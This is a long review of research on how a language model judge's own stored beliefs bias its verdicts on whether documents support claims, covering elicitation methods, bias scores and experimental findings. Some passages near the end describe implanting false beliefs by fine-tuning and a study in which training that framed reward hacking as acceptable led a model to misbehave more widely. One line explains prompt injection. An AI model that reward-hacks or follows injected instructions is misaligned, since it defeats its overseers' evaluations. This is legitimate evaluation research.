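# How a Language Model's Own Knowledge Biases Its Judgements of Factual Accuracy

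## What a factuality judge is asked to do and where its own beliefs enter

A language model is a program that produces text, trained on an enormous amount of existing text. It can also check a claim. Given the claim, some instructions and perhaps a document, it returns a verdict such as "supported" or "incorrect". Researchers call a model in this role a judge (some write "evaluator" or "verifier"). Judges now do much of the checking that people used to do, mostly because they are cheap and fast and their verdicts tend to be close to those of human graders.

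A judge model also has a lot of information from training, stored in its weights (the numbers that determine its output), and some of it is wrong or out of date. This stored information is the model's parametric knowledge, as opposed to what it reads in the prompt. If a model consistently gives the same answer without being shown a document, that answer counts as its belief. The word describes behaviour and implies nothing about consciousness.

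Much factuality checking is supposed to depend only on the document, but a judge's own beliefs may lead it to reject a claim that the document supports or accept one that the document doesn't establish.

### What goes in and what comes out

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) describes a general scheme in which a judge receives the item to assess, the criteria, and an instruction either to score items one at a time or to compare them. The judge may also be given a reference to check against. It outputs a score, label or ranking, sometimes with an explanation. Four kinds of work matter for factual accuracy.

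The most familiar task is grading answers against an answer key. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) writes the judge as a function, v = LLM(q, r, c), where q is a question, r is the reference answer that came with the question set, c is the candidate answer from another system, and v is the verdict. Many researchers use a grading prompt that OpenAI published with its SimpleQA test. It allows three grades (correct, incorrect, not attempted) and illustrates them with examples. If the reference names Barack Obama's two daughters, "Malia" alone and "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" are both incorrect, while a hedged answer with both names is correct. The prompt contains no instruction for cases where the judge disbelieves the reference.

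Checking a summary is similar, except that the judge compares it with a document instead of an answer key. The prompt in *Averaging Bias* (2026) supplies a source document and one sentence from a summary of it. The sentence is faithful only if the document directly supports or trivially entails every factual claim in it. The judge must return 0 or 1, and should return 0 when in doubt.

Judges also look for hallucinations, which are things a model makes up. *Nomad* (2026) describes a system that produces reports with citations. Its judge receives a single claim and the text of the cited source, and returns 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for none.

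Fact-checking requires a little more of the judge. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which the judge receives a claim and a set of sentences. It must answer SUPPORT, REFUTE or NOT ENOUGH INFO and identify the sentences it relied on.

A biased judge can distort rankings of models as well as single verdicts. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) presents Google's public ranking of models for factual accuracy. The ranking averages four tests, and automated judges score all four.

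### "Is this true?" and "does this document support it?"

Whether a claim is true and whether a document supports it are different questions that are easy to confuse. A claim is true if it agrees with the world. Under the test in *FactCG* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025), a document, doc, supports a claim, c, if a generic reader would affirm the statement "According to doc, c is true".

A factuality judge may be asked whether a claim is true or whether a given passage supports it. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a passage from an earlier experiment in which the two answers differ. The passage states that Néma is the capital of the Kingdom of France, cites the French government's website, and adds that the royal palace is there. Néma is in fact a town in Mauritania. The claim "Néma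 is the capital of France" is therefore false, but the passage clearly supports it, and a judge should be able to give either verdict depending on what the user asked.

Researchers use the word "factuality" inconsistently. *Nomad* has a "factuality" score that measures support by the cited source, while Cheng and colleagues use the term for both accuracy with respect to a given context and accuracy about the world. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) show in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* that researchers disagree in the same way about "hallucination". Suppose a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, and a model, asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who works on summarization may call that a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while someone who works on open questions may not, because it is true.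 Liu and colleagues want researchers to state the reference world (what counts as true for the task) and the conflict policy (which source takes precedence when two disagree) for every evaluation. For checking a summary, the policy is that the document takes precedence over everything else.

The choice of criterion seems to matter quite a lot, based on an experiment on 900 answers in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026). The paper defines two labels, faithfulness and factual correctness. An answer fails on faithfulness if it contains any claim that the reference answer doesn't entail. It fails on factual correctness only if some claim contradicts the reference or some specific detail is untrue. A correct answer that adds a true detail missing from the short reference therefore fails on faithfulness but passes on factual correctness.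 A human annotator labelled every answer for factual correctness, and seven judges then graded the same answers under prompts built on one criterion or the other.

The annotator found no errors in 147 of 300 answers written by the small model Mistral-7B. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of those 147 as hallucinations under the faithfulness prompt, but only 40 under the correctness prompt. The answers and GPT-5.4's weights were the same both times. Most of the 144 flags may well be correct judgements of faithfulness, so we can't treat a surprising verdict as a sign of bias until we know which question the judge was answering.

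For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, the number of wrong flags on the same answers hardly changed, going from 28 to 24. The model may have let its own knowledge leak into its judgement, excusing true additions even when the prompt called for strict support, or it may have read the prompt loosely. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and Valjakka and colleagues leave the mechanism open.

### The four cases

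Suppose the judge is asked only whether a document supports a claim. The document either supports the claim or doesn't, and the judge may believe the claim, disbelieve it, or have no belief about it. In the last case, belief can't affect the verdict. The table shows what happens if belief influences the verdict, for a judge that believes Paris is the capital of France.

| | Document supports the claim | Document does not support the claim |
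|---|---|---|
| **Judge believes the claim** | Passage and claim both give Paris. Right verdict: supported. Belief pulls the same way. | Claim gives Paris, passage is about French cheese. Right verdict: unsupported. Belief pulls towards **false acceptance**. |
| **Judge disbelieves the claim** | Passage and claim both give Néma. Right verdict: supported. Belief pulls towards **false rejection**. | Claim gives Néma, passage is about French cheese. Right verdict: unsupported. Belief pulls the same way. |

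Real judges make both errors. Deng and colleagues show Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, checking the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London. The model answers SUPPORT when the source text includes the sentence that establishes the claim. When the researchers delete that sentence, the model can still answer SUPPORT and cite another sentence that doesn't establish the claim. This second answer is a false acceptance even though the claim is true.

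Lee and colleagues give an example of the opposite error. They asked a judge to grade an answer to the question of who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, and deliberately supplied "Bing Russell" as the reference answer. The candidate answer also named Bing Russell. In its written reasoning, the judge noted that the reference was incorrect and that the answer should be Shere Khan. It then graded the candidate incorrect, even though the candidate matched the reference. The table leaves out truth because an accurate belief can lead to a wrong verdict on support, just as a mistaken one can.

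Using three labels makes another error possible. If the document neither supports nor contradicts a claim, the right answer is NOT ENOUGH INFO, but a judge that disbelieves the claim may answer REFUTE because of that belief. Evaluations that merge those two labels into a single "unsupported" label can't detect this error.

In the two cells where belief and support agree, the judge gets the right answer whichever one it used. A judge that ignored the document and answered from belief would score 90% on a test where the two agree for 90 claims in every 100, and that score would look like careful reading. Belief and support probably agree often in tests built from Wikipedia, since developers almost certainly train their models on Wikipedia. Deng and colleagues make the same point about fact-checking: high accuracy doesn't show whether a judge depends on the evidence. Whether it does is visible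 only in belief conflicts, where the document or reference contradicts the judge's belief, and in claims the judge believes but whose evidence has been removed.

### When there is no document

Sometimes a user asks whether a claim is true and supplies nothing to check it against. The judge then has only its own beliefs to go on, so the task requires it to use them.

The risk here is that a judge's false belief goes unnoticed. In one worked case in Liu and colleagues, a model names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which Jon Fosse won. A judge with the same false belief will accept the answer, and nothing in the prompt could correct the judge. This is more likely when the same model writes and checks the answer, because the writer and the checker share their mistakes.

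Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, argues that factual truth lies outside the model, and that in the worst case no signal inside it can certify that an answer is true. By contrast, checking whether evidence supports an answer requires only the answer and the evidence. Outside the worst case, some detectors do catch factual errors by asking a model the same question repeatedly and looking for disagreement, but this method misses false beliefs that the model states consistently.

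The obvious fix is to give the judge a reference answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this especially for factual tasks where the judge may lack reliable knowledge. The advice is sound as long as the judge follows the reference, but it may be least likely to do so when it has a firm and mistaken belief, which is also when it most needs the reference.

### When prior knowledge belongs in the verdict

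A judge told to "use only the document" still needs some prior knowledge to read it. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes knowledge of language, which it treats as background to any text, from knowledge of the world, but the distinction isn't always clear. In one of its examples, an article reports that the golfer Jack Nicklaus first put on a green jacket in 1963, at a younger age than anyone before him, and had six of them by 1986. A model's summary says he won the Masters Tournament six times. A golf fan would read this as a paraphrase, but other readers would have to look up that the Masters champion receives a green jacket.

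Ding and colleagues call such a sentence Out-Dependent, meaning that the document implies it only when combined with world knowledge. About 9% of the summary sentences they annotated were Out-Dependent. These sentences have no agreed right verdict until someone specifies how much outside knowledge is allowed, so researchers who count every acceptance of one as bias are partly measuring how vague their own guidelines are.

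Other tasks, including open fact-checking and some mixed tasks, explicitly require world knowledge. In one mixed task, the image test that Cheng and colleagues describe, the judge must flag any statement that contradicts a human-written list of facts, the image itself or common knowledge.

Judging an answer only against its source is harder to defend when the source itself is corrupt. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) gives the example of a question about whether a toothache can be treated at home. The reference answer was just "Yes". The passage recommended using sandpaper on the decayed part and putting a few drops of motor oil on the tooth, and the candidate answer repeated all of this. GPT-4o, acting as judge, marked the answer incorrect and cited the danger. Strictly speaking, this broke the instruction to compare the answer with the reference, but few people would want a judge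 to accept such advice without comment. Sun and colleagues also warn that forcing models to follow their context blindly could make prompt injection easier. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in a document for the model to carry out.

A sensible solution is for the judge to report its verdict and its objection separately, returning "supported" with a note that the source looks wrong. If the judge changes the verdict, the user can't tell whether the document didn't address the claim or the judge disagreed with the document. Recording both answers is practical. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), a test of how models describe places, scores each claim on whether it could have come from the supplied brief and separately on whether it is correct.

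Outside these situations, a judge that grades against a reference should follow the reference. Lee and colleagues argue this because facts change over time and differ between regions, so a reference can easily be newer or more local than anything the judge learned in training. One could object that their own references are deliberately absurd, and that a judge that rejects Bing Russell is showing good sense. They accept that such pairs can look implausible, but reply that the judge's role is still to follow the evaluation instructions. That seems right, but it doesn't establish how often judges override a reference that is true and merely newer than their training, which is the case that would do the most damage in practice.

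### Origins in question answering

This research grew out of work on question answering, where a model answers from a passage instead of grading someone else's answer. Kortukov and colleagues recount that Longpre and colleagues swapped names inside passages in 2021 and found that models relied too heavily on memory, while later studies found models more likely to follow a contradicting passage if it read coherently. Kortukov and colleagues tested models with real documents that corrected a model's mistake, and their three main models kept the old answer in at most 6.2% of cases on any dataset. *MemoReason* (2026) found that models do worse on documents about invented entities than on familiar ones, but that their wrong answers are usually not the remembered fact.

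In question answering, a model's answer often shows whether it came from the passage or from memory. For example, when asked which disease Nikola Tesla contracted in 1873, one model answered malaria from memory, but the passage gives cholera. Its answer after reading the passage therefore shows which source it used. A factuality judge outputs only "supported" or "unsupported", and either verdict could have come from the document or from memory. Researchers therefore have to find out what the judge believes separately, without showing it the document.

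## How to find out what a judge believes and score the bias

A judge's beliefs are hard to measure because its answers depend on how it is asked, and some of the things that distort those answers also distort the verdicts researchers want to explain.

### Asking whether the claim is true

McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, asked models whether a statement was true, false or unknown. They compared the answers with the same models' judgements of whether another sentence implied the statement, and found a link between the two. Without the "unknown" option, a model would have to guess when it knew nothing about a claim, and researchers would mistake the guess for a belief.

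One fault of this method is that the prompt contains the claim, as in "Is it true that Queen formed in London?", and models often agree with whatever a prompt asserts, a tendency called sycophancy. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du and Wastl, 2026) compared 19 ways for a user to express a belief, varying tone and certainty among other things. The phrasing changed how often models followed the user instead of their own prior knowledge. Bigger models and instruction-tuned ones (trained further to follow requests) tended to follow the user less. However, Sun and colleagues cite earlier work in which size and instruction tuning made sycophancy worse, so it isn't safe to assume that a stronger judge is free of it.

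Models can also be biased towards answering "no". *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found this bias in English prompts, usually even when "no" meant agreement. A researcher may therefore record disbelief when the model has no belief.

In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, Song, Yu and Yoon (2025) have the model choose between a statement, its negation and "I don't know", so that it doesn't have to answer "yes" or "no". They shuffle the order of the options three times and keep a question only if the model makes the same choice every time. This lets them sort questions into those the model gets right, those it gets wrong and those it can't answer.

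Their results also show why the options should be full statements. They added a "don't know" option to plain yes/no questions that Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, had answered correctly in the earlier probe. The model moved about 60% of its "no" answers to "don't know", but only 9% of its "yes" answers. With full statements as options, it moved only 9% of the answers that corresponded to "no". A yes/no/unknown question can therefore make disbelief look like ignorance, at least in some models, and an audit that relied on one would miss many of the claims the model disbelieves, which are the ones the audit most needs.

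### Having the model answer unaided

A researcher can also ask the model an open question. To test the claim "Queen formed in London", for example, the researcher would ask where Queen formed. This question contains no claim for the model to agree with, and it can't be answered with "no". Lee and colleagues used this method with their judges and checked whether each judge's unaided answer conflicted with the reference answer.

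A model can believe a claim that it doesn't produce. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Gemma-2-2B, a very small Google model. The model answers "yes" when asked whether poodles are mammals, but it is fairly unlikely to complete "A poodle is a kind of" with "mammal". The two results are consistent, because "dog" is also right. As *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) points out, a model has to divide its probability among all the correct answers when it writes one, but not when it checks one.

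Other disagreements are harder to justify. The same Gemma model's most likely completion of "Olives are a kind of" is "fruit", yet it answers "no" when asked whether olives are fruit. Rodriguez and colleagues tested only models with two or three billion weights, so larger judges may well be more consistent.

It isn't obvious whether to count a judge's unaided answer or its yes/no answer about the claim as its belief. A judge receives a finished claim, so the yes/no answer is probably closer to what it does when grading, but it is also more prone to sycophancy. It is safer to collect both answers and keep only the claims on which they agree. This requires deciding whether the unaided answer matches the claim. Song and colleagues gave a similar matching job to GPT-4o, whose own beliefs could bias the result.

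### Asking more than once

Small changes in a question's wording can change a model's answer. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that when researchers paraphrased multiple-choice questions, models kept to a single answer on about 70–85% of them on average and gave two to four different answers on the rest.

Asking for a probability instead of a choice doesn't remove the problem. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) asked models for probabilities on four datasets. Repeating the same prompt gave probabilities with an average standard deviation of 0.09 to 0.11, depending on the model. Telling the model how its answer would be scored typically shifted the probabilities by 0.07 to 0.22. A model that gives a claim a probability of 0.55 could therefore easily put it below 0.5 the next time.

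*Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) averages the answers to five questions, in formats that include agreement scales, yes/no and true/false. Averaging reduces random variation, but if most of the formats bias the answers in the same direction, the average will be biased too.

Sun and colleagues use a stricter filter. They show the model a question with one candidate answer and ask whether the answer is correct, yes or no, then repeat this with a contradictory answer. The model counts as having a belief only if it accepts one answer and rejects the other under every version of the prompt. A model that agrees with everything accepts both answers, and a model that always says "no" rejects both, so neither passes. A model with a weaker leaning either way can still pass. They say that the filter reduces sycophancy but doesn't eliminate it, and they treat the surviving beliefs as a "conservative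 lower bound".

Out of nearly 13,700 questions, the filter kept 6,217 for Qwen2.5-7B and 177 for OLMo2-7B, an open model of about the same size. OLMo2-7B is unlikely to know that much less, and it may have answered "yes" to both candidates more often. Because the two sets of questions are so different, a researcher who wants to compare the models' bias should use questions that the filter kept for both. The beliefs that pass the filter are also likely to be unusually firm, so the bias they produce may be larger than average.

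Even a belief that passes doesn't always carry over to another question format. Sun and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions, told them to answer from their own beliefs, and supplied a passage that agreed with those beliefs. Still, only about 63% of Mistral-7B's answers matched its supposed beliefs, compared with 89% of GPT-5.2's.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested whether a model has one belief behind its various answers. The researchers gave models 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three areas, such as screening patients for kidney disease. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. The researchers fitted a statistical model in which a single hidden number between 0 and 1, the degree of belief, drives all 16 answers. For the most capable models, this number predicted answers that had been held back, and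 asking just once for a probability recovered over 90% of its predictive performance. Weaker models were less coherent, and often became more reluctant to act when the same decision was presented as a bet.

This is decent support for treating belief as a pattern in behaviour, at least in strong models, although these cases were uncertain predictions rather than settled facts. Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's beliefs shift as it reasons. In the two models they examined for this, roughly half of the variation in the probabilities a model gave for the same case depended on the reasoning it had written first. A judge that reasons before its verdict may therefore end up with a different belief, so researchers should elicit beliefs with reasoning switched on if the judge will use it.

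### Using the probability of the text

A language model assigns a probability to each next token (a word or part of a word), which makes it possible to measure how expected a claim is without asking anything. The usual measure is perplexity. For a claim of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(token given all earlier tokens)),

where the sum runs over the tokens of the claim. A low value means that the model finds the text unsurprising. Since there is no question, the model can't be agreeing with one or leaning towards "no".

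Perplexity measures more than belief. Rare names and clumsy phrasing raise it even when a claim is true, and a popular myth in familiar words may have very low perplexity. Comparing two versions of a claim that differ in one name reduces the effect of phrasing, but one name may still be more common. McKenna and colleagues mention perplexity as an alternative to their true/false/unknown query, but note that it isn't always available, for example with GPT-3.

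### Implanting a belief

Every method so far sorts claims by beliefs the judge already has. The claims it believes probably differ from those it disbelieves in other ways, such as involving better-known people, and documents about familiar subjects may be easier to check. To show that belief itself changes verdicts, an experimenter would need to change the belief while keeping the claim and the document the same.

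Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, studied a way of doing this called synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model writes many articles, textbook passages and other documents in which a false fact is true. In their main experiments, they mixed 40,000 of these with 40,000 ordinary web documents and trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture. One of the false facts was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F).

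They then tested whether the model used the fact in related tasks, whether it kept the belief when challenged, and whether its internal activity resembled that for real knowledge. Telling a model the fact in a persuasive prompt affected its behaviour, but the model tended to drop the belief when challenged. Editing the weights directly worked poorly throughout. Training on documents usually worked, except when the fact contradicted basic knowledge, as with an inverse cube law of gravity.

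When they asked trained models to find what was false in a text containing the implanted fact, the models usually missed it, which resembles a judge accepting a false claim it believes. However, the model trained on the gravity fact used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text. Because a belief can appear in one task and not in another, researchers should check an implanted belief with a task close to judging.

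To test whether a belief causes the bias, researchers could give a judge a document that supports the claim that cakes bake at 350°F and record how often it accepts the claim. They would then implant the belief that cakes bake at 450°F and run exactly the same prompt again. If the judge now rejects the claim more often, the new belief is the likely reason. Training a second copy of the judge on the same number of documents about an unrelated fact would show how much of the change came from the extra training itself.

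The second copy matters because this training can do other damage. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that models trained on a single false fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones, which could easily affect how they read a document. They also trained one model on documents about thousands of facts, each preceded by the fact in a special tag, so that it would later believe any new fact placed in the tag. On simple questions, the rate at which the model acted on a new fact without citing the prompt rose from 9% to 86%, and the model kept most of its sense of what is real. When challenged, it abandoned the fact more readily than models trained on one fact did. Testing a judge this way also puts the fact in the prompt next to the document, so a changed verdict might only show that the judge was following the prompt.

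Implanting a belief doesn't avoid the problem of elicitation either, because researchers have to check it with the same methods they would use for any other belief (*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, 2025). Passing those checks may not be enough, as Jose and Stastny (2026) found in *Shallow Beliefs*. They trained a model on documents that presented reward hacking (cheating to get a high score on a task) as acceptable, hoping that learning to cheat would then not make it misbehave more widely. The model passed their belief tests but misbehaved even more after it learned to cheat. The documents worked as intended when they added a new association, but not when they had to override an old one. Unchanged verdicts after implanting a belief in a judge would therefore be weak evidence against bias, since the belief might not have taken hold properly. A clear change that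 was absent in the control copy would be much stronger evidence of bias.

### Two scores for the bias

Once researchers know which claims a judge believes and which claims the document supports, they can calculate two scores:

- **False-rejection gap:** the percentage of disbelieved supported claims that the judge rejects, minus the percentage of believed supported claims that it rejects.
- **False-acceptance gap:** the percentage of believed unsupported claims that the judge accepts, minus the percentage of disbelieved unsupported claims that it accepts.

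Both gaps are positive if verdicts lean towards the judge's beliefs, and zero if belief makes no difference. A judge that wrongly rejects one supported claim in ten, whatever it believes, is too strict but has no false-rejection gap. The scores also measure the two kinds of error separately, whereas Lee and colleagues' score for swapped references compares overall accuracy before and after the swap. Neither score includes claims about which the judge has no belief, but these are worth testing as a baseline to see whether belief makes the judge more lenient or disbelief makes it harsher.

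### A worked audit

The numbers in this example are invented. A judge checks 400 claims, with 100 in each case.

| Case | Accepted | Rejected | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported, believed | 96 | 4 | 4 false rejections |
| Supported, disbelieved | 81 | 19 | 19 false rejections |
| Unsupported, believed | 12 | 88 | 12 false acceptances |
| Unsupported, disbelieved | 3 | 97 | 3 false acceptances |

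The false-rejection gap is 19 − 4 = 15 percentage points, and the false-acceptance gap is 12 − 3 = 9 points. Some of this could be luck. For two error rates p₁ and p₂, measured on n₁ and n₂ claims, the approximate 95% interval around the gap is

±1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂).

This gives about ±8.6 points for the first gap and ±7.2 for the second. Both intervals exclude zero, so the judge seems to be biased in both directions, but the false-acceptance gap could be from about 2 to 16 points. Halving the width of the intervals would take four times as many claims. The formula assumes that the claims are independent. If many came from the same few documents, the true uncertainty would be larger.

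If the judge's beliefs were recorded wrongly for a random 10% of the claims in each group, the expected gaps would shrink to 12 and 7.2 points, and the interval around the smaller gap would just reach zero. Errors that affect both the belief answer and the verdict are worse, because they can create a gap where there is no bias. For example, a judge that tends to say "no" to awkwardly worded claims may say that such a claim is false and also that the document doesn't support it. Using full statements as options for the belief question should make this less likely.

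Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this bias. The judge gets 362 of the 400 verdicts right, or 90.5%. It would score 96.5% on a test set containing only supported claims it believes and unsupported claims it disbelieves, but 84.5% on one containing only supported claims it disbelieves and unsupported claims it believes. The first test set would hide the bias, and McKenna and colleagues warned in 2023 that scores on such items are misleadingly high.

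## Studies that sort verdicts by what the judge believes

In 2023, McKenna and colleagues tested whether belief affects the verdicts of Meta's LLaMA-65B, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM-540B, which were among the largest models of the time.

The task was natural language inference, in which a model reads one sentence (the premise) and decides whether a second sentence (the hypothesis) follows from it. This is like checking a claim against a one-sentence document. "Google bought YouTube" entails "Google owns YouTube", but the reverse doesn't hold, because a company can come to own another without buying it. The main test set, Levy/Holt, has 1,784 such pairs, and half are real entailments. Each prompt included four worked examples, because the models did little better than chance without them.

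The researchers then sorted the verdicts by the model's answers to their true/false/unknown question about the hypothesis alone. If the model answered "true", they called the hypothesis "attested", assuming it had appeared in the model's training text. They used the term "attestation bias" for the tendency to accept attested hypotheses regardless of the premise.

### The random-premise test

On the ordinary pairs, GPT-3.5 answered "entails" for 77.6% of the hypotheses it considered true and 63.6% of the others. This difference is weak evidence of bias, since the real entailments in the test set may happen to involve better-known facts.

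To rule this out, the researchers replaced the verb phrase in each premise with a random one and left the names and the hypothesis unchanged. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" became "George Bush resided in Texas", while the hypothesis was still "George Bush is a politician from Texas". A premise with a random verb phrase is very unlikely to entail the hypothesis, so the right answer is almost always "doesn't follow", and an answer of "entails" is almost always a false acceptance.

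GPT-3.5 wrongly accepted 41.3% of the hypotheses it believed and 18.8% of the others, a ratio of 2.2. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA and 2.0 for PaLM. Those two models had only been through pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, so the bias doesn't depend on later training to follow instructions. Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true barely changed its answers.

The "others" include hypotheses that GPT-3.5 labeled unknown as well as those it labeled false. The 22.5-point difference is therefore not quite the false-acceptance gap defined earlier, which compares believed claims only with disbelieved ones.

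The researchers inspected the random premises by hand and found that 9.6% entailed their hypotheses by accident, with another 3.8% undecided. If these accidents were spread evenly over the two groups, they would make the ratio look smaller than it is, because they add legitimate acceptances to both. They would be more of a problem if concentrated among the believed hypotheses. Suppose the whole 9.6% fell in that group, believed hypotheses made up half of the set, and GPT-3.5 accepted every accidental entailment. It would still have wrongly accepted about 27% of the remaining believed hypotheses, compared with 18.8% of the others. So this flaw probably doesn't explain the result, although it makes the exact ratios uncertain.

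### Names as keys to memory

The random-premise test still compares different hypotheses, and the ones the model believes may be unusual in other ways. McKenna and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which they changed the names but kept the logic. For example, "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", as it would for any place and any food. They replaced the original names with placeholders ("location X exports tons of food Y"), real names that are rare in news text, and real names that are common in it. A model that relied only on the sentences' meaning would give the same answers each time.

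GPT-3.5's recall, the percentage of real entailments it accepted, was 92.3% with the original names. It fell to 75.7% with placeholders, 66.5% with rare names and 55.3% with common ones. With common names, LLaMA's recall fell from 68.4% to 53.7% and PaLM's from 76.2% to 52.4%. Precision, the percentage of "entails" answers that were right, changed much less. The researchers concluded that models use names to look up what they remember, even though the names are irrelevant to the inference.

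Common names did more harm than rare ones, which is a little surprising. McKenna and colleagues suggest that the more text about something a model was trained on, the worse it is at drawing a new inference about it. The recall figures also fit another explanation. The model may have learned enough about Helsinki to judge "Helsinki exports Granny Smith" false, but too little about a rarely mentioned place to judge what it exports. In that case, the lower recall for common names would be ordinary false rejection caused by disbelief.

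The effect was also weaker on RTE-1, an older test set with longer and more varied sentences. Common names lowered GPT-3.5's recall there from 96.5% to 80.5%, but lowered PaLM's only from 84% to 82%. LLaMA did better with rare names than with the original ones.

A newer model shows a similar dependence on names when it is given no document. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (Lu and Setiawan, 2026) asked Alibaba's Qwen3-14B whether 2,554 real-world claims were true, first as written and then with the names masked. The model correctly judged 42% of the true claims with the names visible and only 13% with them masked. Its overall accuracy fell only from 71.0% to 67.8%, because it answered "false" more often, and always answering "false" would have been right 67.9% of the time.

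This is decent evidence that names help the model recall what it has memorized, but not that it used those memories wrongly, since it had no other information to use. Masking can also make a claim nonsensical. In one of the paper's examples, the software labelled COVID-19 as a person, so "Russia has developed a new vaccine to fight COVID-19" became a claim about a vaccine to fight a person. The model's probability that the claim was true fell from 1.00 to 0.00, which may have been a sensible response.

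### When the right answer goes against the belief

McKenna and colleagues also measured how much the bias affects accuracy. They divided the original pairs into those where belief pointed to the right answer and those where it pointed to the wrong one. "Google bought YouTube, so Google owns YouTube" belongs in the first group, because the hypothesis is well known and does follow. The reverse, "Google owns YouTube, so Google bought YouTube", belongs in the second, because the hypothesis is just as well known but doesn't follow from ownership.

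The table gives each group's scores with the original names and with placeholders. The score summarizes precision and recall across all confidence thresholds, scaled so that guessing gets 0 and a perfect classifier gets 100.

| Model | Original names, belief agrees with the right answer | Original names, belief disagrees | Placeholders, belief agrees | Placeholders, belief disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
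| LLaMA-65B | 65.5 | 8.1 | 52.1 | 34.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 67.1 | 18.8 |
| PaLM-540B | 79.1 | 31.5 | 58.1 | 46.6 |

With the original names, GPT-3.5 looks like a very good judge on one group and is close to guessing on the other. The researchers checked whether quirks of wording had caused this gap by replacing each model's own belief with a majority vote of the three models. GPT-3.5's scores became 70.8 and 23.5, a gap about a third smaller but still large. The gaps for LLaMA and PaLM grew slightly.

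The results again depend on the test set. On RTE-1, GPT-3.5 scored 84.6 on one group and 47.5 on the other, while PaLM scored 87.1 and 83.4, a gap of only 3.7 points.

### What masking the names does

Replacing names with placeholders narrows the gap for all three models on Levy/Holt. Scores rise where the model's belief disagrees with the right answer, but they also fall where it agrees, because the model loses a hint that was useful in those cases.

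Masking also suggests that belief doesn't explain the whole gap. With the names masked, GPT-3.5 called only two of the hypotheses true, so it had almost no beliefs about particular facts to rely on. Yet its scores on the same two groups of pairs were still 48 points apart, compared with 74 before. The groups must differ in some other way that affects GPT-3.5's scores, perhaps in wording or difficulty. For LLaMA and PaLM, masking removed more than two thirds of the gap, which fits the memory explanation better.

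Word frequency is one such difference that McKenna and colleagues could measure. Specific words tend to be rarer than general ones, and a specific statement often entails a general one, as "sprint" entails "run". A model can therefore do fairly well by answering "entails" whenever the premise uses a rarer verb phrase than the hypothesis, regardless of what either means. They call this the relative frequency bias. They estimated the frequencies from Google's counts of phrases in books, since they couldn't search the models' training data.

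Masking the names made this second bias stronger. With random premises and placeholders, the models were 1.6 (LLaMA), 1.8 (GPT-3.5) and 2.0 (PaLM) times as likely to answer "entails" wrongly when the premise had the rarer phrase. On the original pairs, the models scored higher when word frequency pointed to the right answer than when it pointed to the wrong one, and masking widened the average gap from 10.1 to 16.1 points. Masking did make false acceptances less common overall, but an auditor who masks names and finds a lower error rate shouldn't assume that the remaining verdicts come from careful reading.

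### Newer models

The models in the 2023 experiments are now very old, and the Levy/Holt sentences are much shorter and simpler than the documents judges usually read. The bias could just have been a weakness of models that couldn't do the task properly.

McKenna and colleagues ran a small test of GPT-4 without worked examples, using the majority belief of the other three models in place of GPT-4's own. GPT-4's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 85.1 where that belief agreed with the right answer (chance was 70.3) and 67.6 where it disagreed (chance was 62.0). GPT-4 was therefore only slightly better than chance when the belief was wrong.

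*LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (Cheng, Wang and Steedman, 2025) replicated the word-frequency bias on Levy/Holt in two sizes of Llama 3, in Mistral-7B and in a small version of DeepSeek-R1. The biggest model, Llama-3-70B, scored 84.3 on pairs that fit the frequency rule and 70.6 on pairs that broke it (guessing usually scores about 50). Training the models on extra inference examples widened the gap in every case. Llama-3-8B's score rose from 74.0 to 85.2 on pairs that fit the rule, but only from 61.7 to 62.5 on the others. These experiments didn't sort the pairs by belief, so they support the warning about masking but aren't evidence of the attestation bias itself.

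Two other studies come closer to testing the effect of belief, though neither repeats the random-premise test. Psychologists have known since the 1980s that people more readily accept an argument as valid if they find its conclusion believable. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested for this effect in models that judged syllogisms, and most of them did better when logic and believability agreed. *MemoReason* found that the familiarity of names also matters. Swapping real entities for invented ones lowered scores mainly on questions that required inference, where they fell by around 10%.

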